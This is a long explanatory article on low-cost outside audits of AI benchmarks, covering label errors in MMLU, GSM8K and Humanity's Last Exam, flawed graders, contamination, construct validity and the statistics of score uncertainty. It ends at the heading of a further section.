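# Low-cost outside audits that found errors and validity flaws in AI benchmarks

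## The parts of a benchmark and how each can fail

An AI benchmark is a fixed test on which researchers score and compare models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a dataset joined to a metric, which represents some task or ability and which a research community has adopted as its shared standard for comparison. In the 1960s buyers ran benchmark programs to choose between computers, and from the 1980s researchers in speech recognition and machine translation, funded by the US defence agency DARPA, competed on shared data under a common scorer. Benchmarks are now widely used, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 of them in 61 release documents from large AI developers. Outside researchers, often using very little computing power, have examined benchmarks they had no part in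 building and found wrong answers, scoring programs that reject correct work, and scores that do not measure the ability named in the benchmark's title.

A benchmark consists of items, which are single questions or tasks. The answer key lists the answer that counts as correct for each item (papers also call these answers "ground truth" or "labels"). A grader, usually a program, compares the model's response with the key and marks it right or wrong. The score is normally accuracy, the percentage of items marked right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score.

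Three benchmarks come up repeatedly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, with about 1,000 reserved for testing. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can change code to resolve 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects.

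SWE-bench grades a model's code change by running tests on the changed code, rather than by comparing it with a list of answers. The tests are programs that the model does not see. Each task also has a reference patch, which is the code change that human programmers originally made. At least one of the tests must fail before the reference patch is applied and pass afterward. Further tests, typically about fifty, check that the change has not broken anything else.

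### Four faults

A label error is an item whose recorded answer is wrong, or which has no correct answer or more than one. If a question asks how many minutes there are in three hours and the answer key lists 160, a model that answers 180 loses the mark. Auditors' definitions vary. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) also count questions too unclear to answer and options garbled in copying from the source. Such items affect the arithmetic below in much the same way as label errors.

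Grading can fail even when the answer key is correct, because the grader may compare the model's answer with the key incorrectly. If the key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a program that compares characters marks the answer wrong. Researchers at Stanford AI Lab describe a similar grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". They point out that this fault takes longer to find by hand than a wrong key, since the reviewer has to read the models' answers as well as the question.

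In software benchmarks, the tests that grade solutions can be too strict or too lenient. An overly strict test rejects correct solutions because it requires details the task never stated. For example, a task might call for an error message when a file is empty, while the hidden test requires the exact wording in the reference patch. A lenient test passes wrong or incomplete solutions. If the task is to sort a list and the test uses only a list already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass.

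Contamination means that a benchmark's items or answers were in the model's training data. If a teacher posts a physics quiz online with its answers, a model trained on that page may answer a question correctly but fail when someone changes the numbers. Solution leakage means that the answer is in the material the model receives during the test, for instance in a comment under the bug report it is asked to resolve.

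Weak construct validity is the hardest fault to see, because it can be present even when every item is sound. The construct is the ability a benchmark claims to measure, such as mathematical reasoning, and construct validity is how far a score supports claims about that ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides GSM8K into a construct (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering school word problems) and a metric (an exact match with the answer key). A poor fit between the construct and the task, or between the task and the metric, weakens the claim. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The numbers in such an exam are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is poor evidence about calculations with large numbers, even if the answer key contains no mistakes.

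Suppose a reading test has an answer key with no errors, but the correct option is always the longest. A program that counts letters would get full marks. Real benchmarks have milder versions of this flaw. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and soda. Soda is the only drink, so a model can get the correct answer by picking the odd one out.

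In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how far such cues go by training a small, four-billion-parameter model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where blind guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, it reached 41%, where guessing gives 10%. The researchers suspect that the extra wrong options, which a language model wrote, caused this high score. This shortcut is therefore a second possible explanation for a model's score, although the researchers acknowledge that their results don't prove a model uses it when it can also read the question.

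HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage, has a flaw that correcting its answer key would not fix. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had a language model check all 10,042 public validation items and compared a sample of its verdicts with human ones. The key gave the wrong ending in about 1% of items, and another 8% had more than one good ending. When they deleted the passage or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, about 68% of the tested models' choices stayed the same. This is probably because the correct endings came from existing text, while a 2018 language model wrote the wrong ones, many of which were ungrammatical or absurd.

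### What label errors do to a score

Let e be the share of bad items in a benchmark, a the model's accuracy on the good items, and g the rate at which its answers agree with the key on the bad ones. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × g

If e = 6.5%, close to the 6.49% that Gema and colleagues estimate for MMLU, then 935 of 1,000 items are good. A model that is right on 95% of the good items misses about 47 of them. If it never agrees with the key on the 65 bad items, it appears to fail 112 times, and 58% of those failures are due to faults in the test. If it agrees with the key on one in four bad items, the chance rate for four options, it loses about 49 marks on them, which is still 51% of its apparent failures.

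| Accuracy on good items | Agreement with key on bad items | Observed score | Share of failures due to bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 88.8% | 58% |
| 95% | 25% | 90.5% | 51% |
| 95% | 37% | 91.2% | 47% |
| 50% | 0% | 46.8% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% | 48.4% | 9% |

The rows for 50% show why bad questions caused little concern at first. GPT-3, the strongest model of its family, scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. A model at that level gets hundreds of sound questions wrong in every thousand, so a few dozen bad ones make up a small share of its failures. That share grows as models improve, because they fail fewer sound questions while the bad ones remain. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes the same problem in its own field, the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, now that leading models get more than nine items in ten right.

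Few audits report g, so the 37% in the table is an estimate from MMLU's virology questions. Gema and colleagues judged 57% of a sample of 100 of these questions to be bad. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on all the virology questions and 0.91 on the good ones in the sample, so the formula gives g ≈ 0.37. This estimate is rough because the two scores come from slightly different sets of questions. A value above chance is unsurprising, since an unclear question can still have a guessable answer.

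Faulty items can make up a much larger share of a model's apparent errors than of the benchmark itself. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked 300 GSM8K items and found 26 badly written and one with a wrong answer, about 9% in all, though they give 5% in their introduction. OpenAI had estimated when it released the benchmark that fewer than 2% of problems had serious errors. After the clean-up, the average model's errors fell from 10.1 to 5.2. The 27 faulty items had therefore accounted for only about five of its errors, so it matched the answer key on roughly four in five of those items. Those five errors were still 48% of its apparent total because it made so few real ones. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, the share was 77%.

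Contamination also raises g, since a model that has memorised the key reproduces its mistakes. A flawless model facing 6.5% bad items should score 93.5%, or about 95% with lucky matches, so a higher score is a reason to suspect contamination. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models did at least as well on bad items as on good ones, which they interpreted as possible memorisation. The GSM8K figures are a reason for caution, because people and models may settle on the same reading of a sloppy question.

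Label errors can also matter at low scores if there are enough of them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines 10,980 difficult images on which the best model scored 42.5%. Accepting corrected labels as well as the original ones raised that score to 53.0%. For the five most accurate models, between 31% and 37% of the answers originally marked wrong were on images that the study's AI judges called mislabelled. The estimate based on human labels is that 36% of the images are mislabelled, more than five times the error rate in the MMLU example.

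### How precise a score is

Even a perfect benchmark gives an imprecise score, because it contains only some of the questions its builders could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool. For a score p on n independent items, each marked right or wrong, the standard error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is the usual 95% confidence interval.

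In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a later collection of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36.11% of 60 Python tasks. Multiplying 0.3611 by 0.6389 and dividing by 60 gives 0.00385, whose square root is 0.062, so the standard error is 6.2 percentage points and the interval runs from 24% to 48%. The runner-up, GLM-4.7, solved 27.22%, with an interval from 17% to 38%. The standard error of the difference between two separately measured scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 8.3 points. The nine-point gap between the models is about the same size, so it does not settle which is better. With 5,000 items and a score of 65.5%, the standard error of a single score would be only 0.7 points.

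Miller adds two corrections, one that reduces the standard error and one that increases it. When two models answer the same items, they tend to get the same ones wrong, so comparing them item by item gives a smaller standard error than treating their scores as separate. Overlapping confidence intervals therefore do not prove that the models perform equally well. Items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. Allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed.

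Adding items to a benchmark shrinks the standard error, but it doesn't reduce the error caused by bad items if the new ones are bad at the same rate. A score can therefore be very precise and still be several points off.

Akhtar and colleagues applied a version of the formula to 60 benchmarks to check whether the top five models on each still differed measurably. On 29 of them, the models were barely distinguishable, with a gap between first and fifth place of less than about 0.6 standard errors. However, the researchers made the unusual choice to replace n with its square root, so a test of 10,000 items counts as 100 and its standard error is ten times larger. With the ordinary n, fewer benchmarks would fall below that threshold.

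### What counts as outside, and as cheap

An outside audit is a check of a benchmark by people who neither built it nor develop the leading models it scores. The definition excludes both groups because builders have reputations to protect and developers benefit when their models' failures are traced to flaws in the test.

"Cheap" here means that an audit needs little computing power, with no large training run and at most modest use of existing models. It may still need a lot of other resources. Gema and colleagues needed 14 experts to go through 5,700 MMLU questions, which takes a great deal of skilled time but almost no computing. Chandak and colleagues' experiment without questions took a little computing and hardly any expert labour.

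Access to models is a separate cost. The Stanford researchers used models' recorded answers from HELM, a public leaderboard, so they could look for suspicious items without running the models themselves. Anyone who alters the questions has to run the models again, and for closed models that means paying the company that owns them. Jimenez and colleagues could afford to test GPT-4 on only a random quarter of the SWE-bench tasks, and they released a smaller set of 300 tasks, SWE-bench Lite, partly because full runs cost so much.

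It is not always clear whether an audit counts as outside. OpenAI hired professional developers to vet tasks from SWE-bench, which it did not build, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that three annotators examined each task. This was not an outside audit, because OpenAI's own models compete on the benchmark. Chizhov and several of his co-authors work at PleIAs, a firm that trains small language models and included one in the HellaSwag experiments. Their audit counts as outside because PleIAs does not make leading models. The audit by Akhtar and colleagues is harder to classify, since they disclose that some members of their coalition, including co-authors, had contributed to models or reported evaluations in the study.

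## Hand-checking the questions of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

In 2023 two amateur checks drew attention to mistakes in MMLU. Philip L, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, and Josh Stapleton were testing SmartGPT, their method for getting better answers from GPT-4, and they published a video pointing out errors in several subjects. Daniel Erenrich wrote in the title of a post that the benchmark was "wrong surprisingly often". MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, replied online under the name Dan H. He guessed that 1–2% of the labels were wrong and said this kind of noise was normal. Testing his guess would take a random sample of questions, because a list of mistakes gives little information about how common they are.

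### Checking 5,700 questions

To build MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and divided them among 14 annotators, about 400 each. The paper describes the annotators as experts, but they were its own authors, and most seem to have been AI researchers rather than specialists in subjects such as virology or law.

The annotators took each question through a fixed series of checks:

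1. Is the question clear and complete? If not, it has an unclear question.
2. Are the four options clear, distinct and relevant? If not, it has unclear options.
3. Does exactly one option answer the question? If not, it has either no correct answer or several.
4. Does the answer key name that option? If not, it has a wrong key.

A question with two faults therefore counts only once, under the earlier one. For example, an unclear question with a wrong answer key counts as unclear.

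To check the answer key, the annotators pasted the question into a search engine and looked for the exam or textbook it came from. If they found the source, they compared its answer with MMLU's and judged for themselves which was right. Otherwise, they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites or from bodies such as the World Health Organization. If they were still unsure, they could mark the question "expert".

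The search for sources also revealed some causes of the errors. In College Chemistry, whoever copied the questions sometimes mishandled those that ran over several lines, turning part of the question into option A and dropping the real option D. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16" but doesn't include it. Many of the wrong answer keys in Virology belong to easy questions, such as what a pandemic is, and Gema and colleagues suspect that the students made mistakes when extracting them from the textbook *Human Virology*.

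Other faults have no known cause. The answer key for one Formal Logic question lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Both formulas state that F and L are true and C is false, so a model that picks the second is marked wrong for an equivalent answer. Some logic courses require brackets around every pair, and the question's author may have considered the second formula badly written. A model can't determine whether that rule applies unless the question states it.

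### How many of MMLU's questions are bad

The annotators found fault with 338 of the 5,700 questions, or 5.9%. The 6.49% estimate for the whole test is slightly higher because it weights each subject by its size. The sample contains 100 questions from every subject, but Professional Law has 1,534 questions in the full test and College Chemistry has only 100. Since 18% of the law sample was faulty, law alone contributes about 276 of the roughly 912 bad questions that the estimate implies among MMLU's 14,042 test questions. Without law the figure would be 5.1%. (The paper's text also mentions "more than 9%", which its own table contradicts. This is probably left over from an earlier version covering 30 subjects, which an appendix still describes.)

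Applying the standard-error formula subject by subject gives a margin of about one percentage point either way, so the sample is consistent with an error rate of about 5.5% to 7.5%. Most of that uncertainty also comes from law, where the sample includes only 100 of 1,534 questions.

| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU | Virology sample |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2% |
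| No correct answer | 0.62% | 4% |
| Several correct answers | 1.54% | 4% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% | 33% |
| All faults | 6.49% | 57% |

Hendrycks's guess looks more accurate when the errors are separated by type, as in this table. If he meant keys that name the wrong option, the audit found them in 1.42% of questions, within his range of 1–2%. Adding the questions with no correct answer or several brings the total to 3.58%, about twice his guess. The remaining 2.9% are badly written or badly copied questions, which he may not have been counting. But if he meant that the errors were spread too thinly to matter, he was wrong, because they are concentrated in a few subjects. After Virology, the worst are Logical Fallacies, with 26 bad questions in 100, and College Chemistry, with 25. The annotators found no bad questions in nine subjects.

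How far to trust the 14 annotators is a separate matter. In five of the worst subjects, three of them judged the same questions, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The annotators' kappa for whether a question was faulty at all was 1.0 in Formal Logic, 0.95 in College Chemistry, 0.71 in Logical Fallacies, 0.67 in Virology and 0.64 in Human Sexuality.

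These kappa values can be converted into approximate numbers of disputed questions. If two annotators each faulted 17% of the Human Sexuality questions, the rate in the final table, they would agree on 72% of the questions by chance (0.17² + 0.83²). A kappa of 0.64 would then mean that they agreed on about 90 questions in 100 and disagreed on ten, which is a lot when only 17 are faulty. For Virology, the same calculation gives about 16 disagreements and 57 faulty questions per 100, so almost any annotator would find a majority of the questions, or close to it, faulty. The paper gives no agreement figures for the other 52 subjects.

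### Whether the errors change the ranking of models

Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors are bad enough to change which model comes first, but their most striking example is weak. In it, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, rises from 16th place in Virology to first when only the sound questions count.

The "before" scores come from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Mai and Liang explain in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that HELM gives every model all the test questions, 166 of them for Virology. Llama scored 0.57 and the leader 0.60, a gap of about five questions. A score of 0.6 on 166 questions has a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. Even accounting for both models having answered the same questions, a three-point gap is well within sampling error.

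The "after" scores cover only the 43 sound questions in the Virology sample. The ten models compared scored between 0.86 and 0.93, or 37 to 40 correct answers. Llama tied for first with three other models, one question ahead of the three tied for fifth. The ranking before the correction covers the whole leaderboard, in which one of the ten models came 56th in another subject, while the ranking after it covers only the ten. Among those ten, Llama was eighth before the correction.

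Some of the score changes reported for Human Sexuality can't have come from removing bad questions. An older version of GPT-4 falls from 0.91 on the subject's 131 questions, or about 12 mistakes, to 0.43 on the 83 sound questions in the sample, or about 47 mistakes. Gema and colleagues present this as further evidence of the damage the errors do, but removing questions can't add mistakes. At least 84% of the questions would have had to be bad to produce that fall, and the annotators faulted 17%. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rises from 0.37 to 0.94, which is also impossible.

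The two columns must therefore come from different runs of the models. The dates also suggest this, since the paper attributes its model answers to a HELM release of 15 May 2024, yet the table includes a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 20 June. Separate runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the answer key. HELM requires each answer to be a bare letter, and Mai and Liang had to give Claude 3 an extra instruction because it kept replying in full sentences. A company's filter that blocks questions about sex would also produce very low scores, though the paper does not explain the low scores. On MMLU as a whole, Mai and Liang's scores differed by up to five points from those the models' makers had reported.

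The effect on the scores themselves still holds. In Virology, all ten models' scores rise by about 26 to 36 points, far more than sampling error could explain. The original scores were therefore a badly misleading measure of what these models knew about viruses.

The effect on rankings depends on how many bad questions there are. If model A is better than model B by Δa on good questions, and B agrees with the key more often than A on bad ones by Δg, then B comes out ahead when

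e × Δg > (1 − e) × Δa

where e is again the share of bad questions. With e at 6.5%, Δg has to be more than 14 times Δa. A true lead of one point would survive unless the two models differed by over 14 points in how often they matched the faulty keys. In Virology, where e is 57%, a difference of three quarters of a point would be enough. So the order of models within the worst subjects means very little, while the order on MMLU as a whole is fairly safe unless the models are very close or one of them has memorised the key.

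### Asking the models of 2024 to find the errors

Hand-checking is slow, and MMLU-Redux left 8,342 test questions unexamined. Gema and colleagues therefore tried using language models to check questions, and compared the results with their own annotations from ten subjects. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, with and without worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and passages retrieved from Wikipedia or the web.

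They scored the models mainly by F2, which combines precision (P), the share of flagged questions that are faulty, and recall (R), the share of faulty questions that the model flags.

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

This formula gives recall more weight than precision, on the reasoning that missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, which a person can dismiss. Claude 3 Opus with Wikipedia passages had the best score, 41.9 out of 100, and caught 83% of the faulty questions.

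A program that flagged every question without reading any would have perfect recall and poor precision. With the error rates in the audit's final table, its F2 would average about 39 over the same ten subjects. The best model of 2024 was therefore barely more useful than no screening, although models have since become much better at detecting errors.

### FutureHouse's check of Humanity's Last Exam

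By 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on MMLU. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), with Hendrycks as senior author, introduced a much harder replacement, *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE). It has 2,500 public questions, 41% of them in mathematics, and most require a short exact answer rather than multiple choice.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the Humanity's Last Exam paper, describes how the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors chose the questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists competed for co-authorship and a share of a $500,000 prize pool. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and only questions that the models got wrong could go forward. People with graduate degrees then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds. After the release, the makers invited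 the public to report mistakes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published a check of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Its staff had been testing their own agent on these questions and found some of the official answers puzzling. They left out questions with images and had specialists in the two fields, helped by FutureHouse's search tools, compare each answer and its written explanation with published research. They estimated that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted 29% of the answers, and released a smaller set of questions that had passed both human and AI checks (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse was an outside auditor, although its own agent's score would look better if the exam was at fault.

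FutureHouse reports an estimate of 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 points. By the usual formula, an interval that narrow would need about 580 questions, but the whole exam has only about 450 in chemistry, biology and medicine. For a sample of 150, 3.7 points is one standard error. If that is where the number came from, the 95% interval is about 22% to 36%. The estimate also covers less than a fifth of the exam. Even if it applied to all 450 questions, it would amount to about 130 bad answers, or 5% of the exam.

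FutureHouse blames the way the makers selected questions. Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. The rule that models must fail each question makes this much more dangerous, because models rarely match a wrong key. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 succeeded. Suppose that every attempt was a different question and that 5% of them, or 3,500, had a wrong key. Nearly all 3,500 would get through, and they would make up about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers.

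By September 2025, Phan and colleagues had responded by adding a further review of the biology, chemistry and health questions to their paper. They reported that experts disagreed with the answer on about 18% of questions. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method. They said this level of disagreement is normal for difficult material, and that physicians often disagree about complex cases.

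The two estimates are closer than they appear, since 25% lies well inside the wider interval for FutureHouse's estimate. They differ mainly in how many reviewers must object before a question counts as flawed. If three reviewers read each question, and each independently objects to 10% of sound questions, then rejecting a question after any objection will reject 27% of the sound ones, while requiring a majority will reject only 3%. But a majority rule will miss a mistake that only one of the three knows enough to see, and that must happen fairly often in an exam of such specialised questions.

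The defence is also hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper's description of the exam, which states that each question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If qualified people disagree about 18% of the answers in these subjects, those questions don't fit that description, whether or not the key is right.

### HLE-Verified

FutureHouse examined questions in two fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, and the models they score on the resulting question set include Qwen. Their study is therefore not an outside audit in the sense used here, and it needed far more labour than most outside groups could pay for.

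In the first stage, specialists from outside companies separately judged each question, its answer and its written explanation. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. Alibaba's reviewers then decided whether the question could stay as written. In the second stage, two teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, models suggested and cross-checked further repairs, and Alibaba's reviewers chose the final version. The repairs could not change what a question was meant to test.

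The reviewers kept 668 questions from Humanity's Last Exam unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but not all of them were wrong. Many of the revisions affect only the explanation, which plays no part in scoring, and others repair notation. A question could be left as uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise to judge it.

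The scores, which cover only the questions without images, give a better estimate of the damage. In the table, "edited" means the question or its answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
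| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

If a model does equally well on the unedited questions both times, its whole gain comes from the edited ones, so dividing its gain on all questions by its gain on the edited questions gives the share that the reviewers edited. For Gemini, that is 7.8 divided by 29.9, or 26%. The share is also 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the question or answer that the reviewers thought they could repair. This share is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology, although it includes some notation faults and excludes the uncertain questions.

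Correcting the exam raised every model's score by eight to twelve points but did not change the models' order, except to separate two that had tied. This fits the inequality above, since all seven models did badly on the faulty questions and none gained much advantage from them.

The corrections also weaken another finding. "Humanity's Last Exam" reported that models are badly overconfident because they give wrong answers while claiming to be sure. But a model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. After the corrections, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 on the edited questions. Much of the overconfidence is still real, since the error on the whole exam fell only from 45 to 36.

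The size of these gains calls for caution, because Grok gets 43% of the edited questions right after correction, but the table implies that it gets only about 24% of the unedited ones. The selection effect may explain this gap too, since an easy question with a wrong key could get into the exam and would be easy to answer correctly once the key was fixed. Some of the unedited questions, particularly the uncertain ones, may also still have wrong keys. Another possible explanation is that the models influenced the new answers. The correcting model was given earlier models' responses to each question, and if their shared mistakes got into the key, scores would rise without the exam becoming more accurate. Human reviewers made the final decisions and did not treat agreement among models as proof, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

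### Wrong keys and disputed answers

Some of the answer keys that these audits rejected are wrong beyond reasonable dispute. One HLE question asks for a formula for the dimension of a certain space in algebraic geometry, for any whole number n. Zhai and colleagues found that the answer key's formula gave wrong values for small n, and replaced it with n(n + 1)/2. Anyone with the training can repeat the check without relying on expert opinion. For example, when n is 1, the space has dimension 1, which matches the new formula.

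Other answers depend on the wording of a rule. One HLE question is about how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine may be used after someone opens it in a sterile environment, and the listed answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the American pharmacy standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials, while ampoules are for immediate use. An independent expert agreed. This answer can also be settled, but only by looking up the standard and reading it closely, which is hard to do in five minutes.

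More checking won't settle some questions. One HLE question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key gave oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published accounts of the Earth's noble gases. The question's author could reply that oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, but then they would be disagreeing about what the question means. MMLU has similar cases. Gema and colleagues found two reputable sources that disagreed about how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013. In the law sample, 11 of the 18 faulty questions had more than one defensible answer and only two had a wrong key. Part of the problem is that the law questions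 assume American law without stating it.

Some questions have faults that are hard to classify. One HLE item concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts if the two are identical. The answer key gave less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips do the arithmetic slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues marked this as incorrect and changed it to 100%, the theoretical answer. But the effect that the question's author described does occur on real machines, so the fault is arguably that the question didn't specify whether it meant theory or practice.

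Whether a question has a wrong answer key or no stable best answer makes little difference to a model's score. Questions with no stable best answer may be usable for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) calls them poor test items because the benchmark treats each label as the truth. The distinction matters more for repairs, since an auditor can replace a wrong key but has to reword or remove a disputed question.

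The meaning of an error rate also varies by subject. Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not pass at the first stage, 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine were definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, about two thirds to three quarters of the answers remained undecided. Part of that gap arose because the specialists they hired came from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and the second stage classified questions from fields with less clear-cut answers as uncertain. Each of the 689 uncertain questions now has a label describing what kind of specialist might resolve it.

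## Finding faulty items with statistics and language models

Most of the 5,700 MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues checked by hand had no errors. If a computer can pick out the questions most likely to be faulty, people can spend their time on those. Auditors usually report the precision of such a screen, since measuring it only requires checking the flagged items. Recall is harder to measure because someone also has to check items that were not flagged.

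### Confident learning

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, screened ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Their method, confident learning, looks for labels that a trained classifier strongly disagrees with. (A classifier is a model that sorts items into a fixed list of classes.) It has four steps:

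1. Train a classifier and have it estimate the probability of each class for every item, using only items whose labels it did not see in training.
2. Estimate how often annotators confuse each pair of classes. A picture labelled "dog" counts as a probable fox if the classifier's confidence in "fox" is at least as high as its average for pictures labelled "fox".
3. Add up these confusions to estimate how many labels are wrong.
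4. Rank the items by their margin and flag that many from the bottom of the list.

margin = probability of the given label − highest probability of any other label

If the classifier gives a picture labelled "dog" a 5% chance of being a dog and a 90% chance of being a fox, the margin is −0.85, so the picture is among the first to be checked.

Northcutt and colleagues then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the flags. Five workers saw each flagged item with its given label and the classifier's alternative, and chose one, both or neither. An item counted as an error unless at least three workers chose the given label alone. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of a dataset's flags and the confirmed errors made up 3.3% of its items, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a huge set of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they confirmed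 2,916 of 5,440 flags, so 5.8% of the 50,000 images had confirmed errors.

The study also measured what the screen had missed, which few later audits have done. Experts looked at 1,934 ImageNet pictures and found errors in 41% of the flagged ones and 16% of the others. Because 89% of ImageNet's pictures were unflagged, these rates imply that the screen missed far more errors than it caught, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. On these figures, the screen caught about a quarter of the errors. More than half of the missed errors were pictures that showed two things, each with its own class. If only labels that did not fit the picture at all are counted as errors, the error rate is about 9% and the screen caught a third of them.

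Their best-known result concerns 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which the workers preferred the classifier's label. On these pictures, NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. But some of the reversal may come from how the researchers chose the pictures. Every corrected label came from a ResNet-50 classifier, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. Similarly, in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the screening classifier belonged to the VGG family, and a small VGG model overtook a larger one. Across all of ImageNet, removing the errors left the ranking essentially unchanged.

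### Reading every question that a model fails

Chat models write free answers rather than choosing from a fixed list, so the simplest sign of a faulty question is an answer that doesn't match the key. Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and read every question where at least one model's answer didn't match. They expected the models' answers to differ from a wrong key, and from one another when a question was badly written. They corrected the wrong keys, removed the badly written questions and called the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

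Bad questions accounted for about half of the models' apparent failures on GSM8K, but this share varied widely between benchmarks. It was above half on eight of the 14 benchmarks where it could be calculated, and reached 93% on SingleEq, a set of simple word problems. It was 5% on MMLU's high school mathematics questions, because only two of the 270 questions were bad. Two logic tests had no bad questions because a program had generated them.

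One hundred of those high school mathematics questions are also in MMLU-Redux, and the two groups of auditors agreed on 99 of them. On the remaining question, according to Vendrow and colleagues, a hand-checker had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Cleaning the benchmarks also exposed real weaknesses that had been easy to dismiss as noise. Each of the 24 leading models of January 2025 failed at least one of the 274 sound GSM8K questions. Some failures followed a pattern. Three models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first one over 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division even when it was already a whole number. For example, it worked out that a school needed 737 buses, then answered 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime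 number.

### Questions that strong models fail and weak models pass

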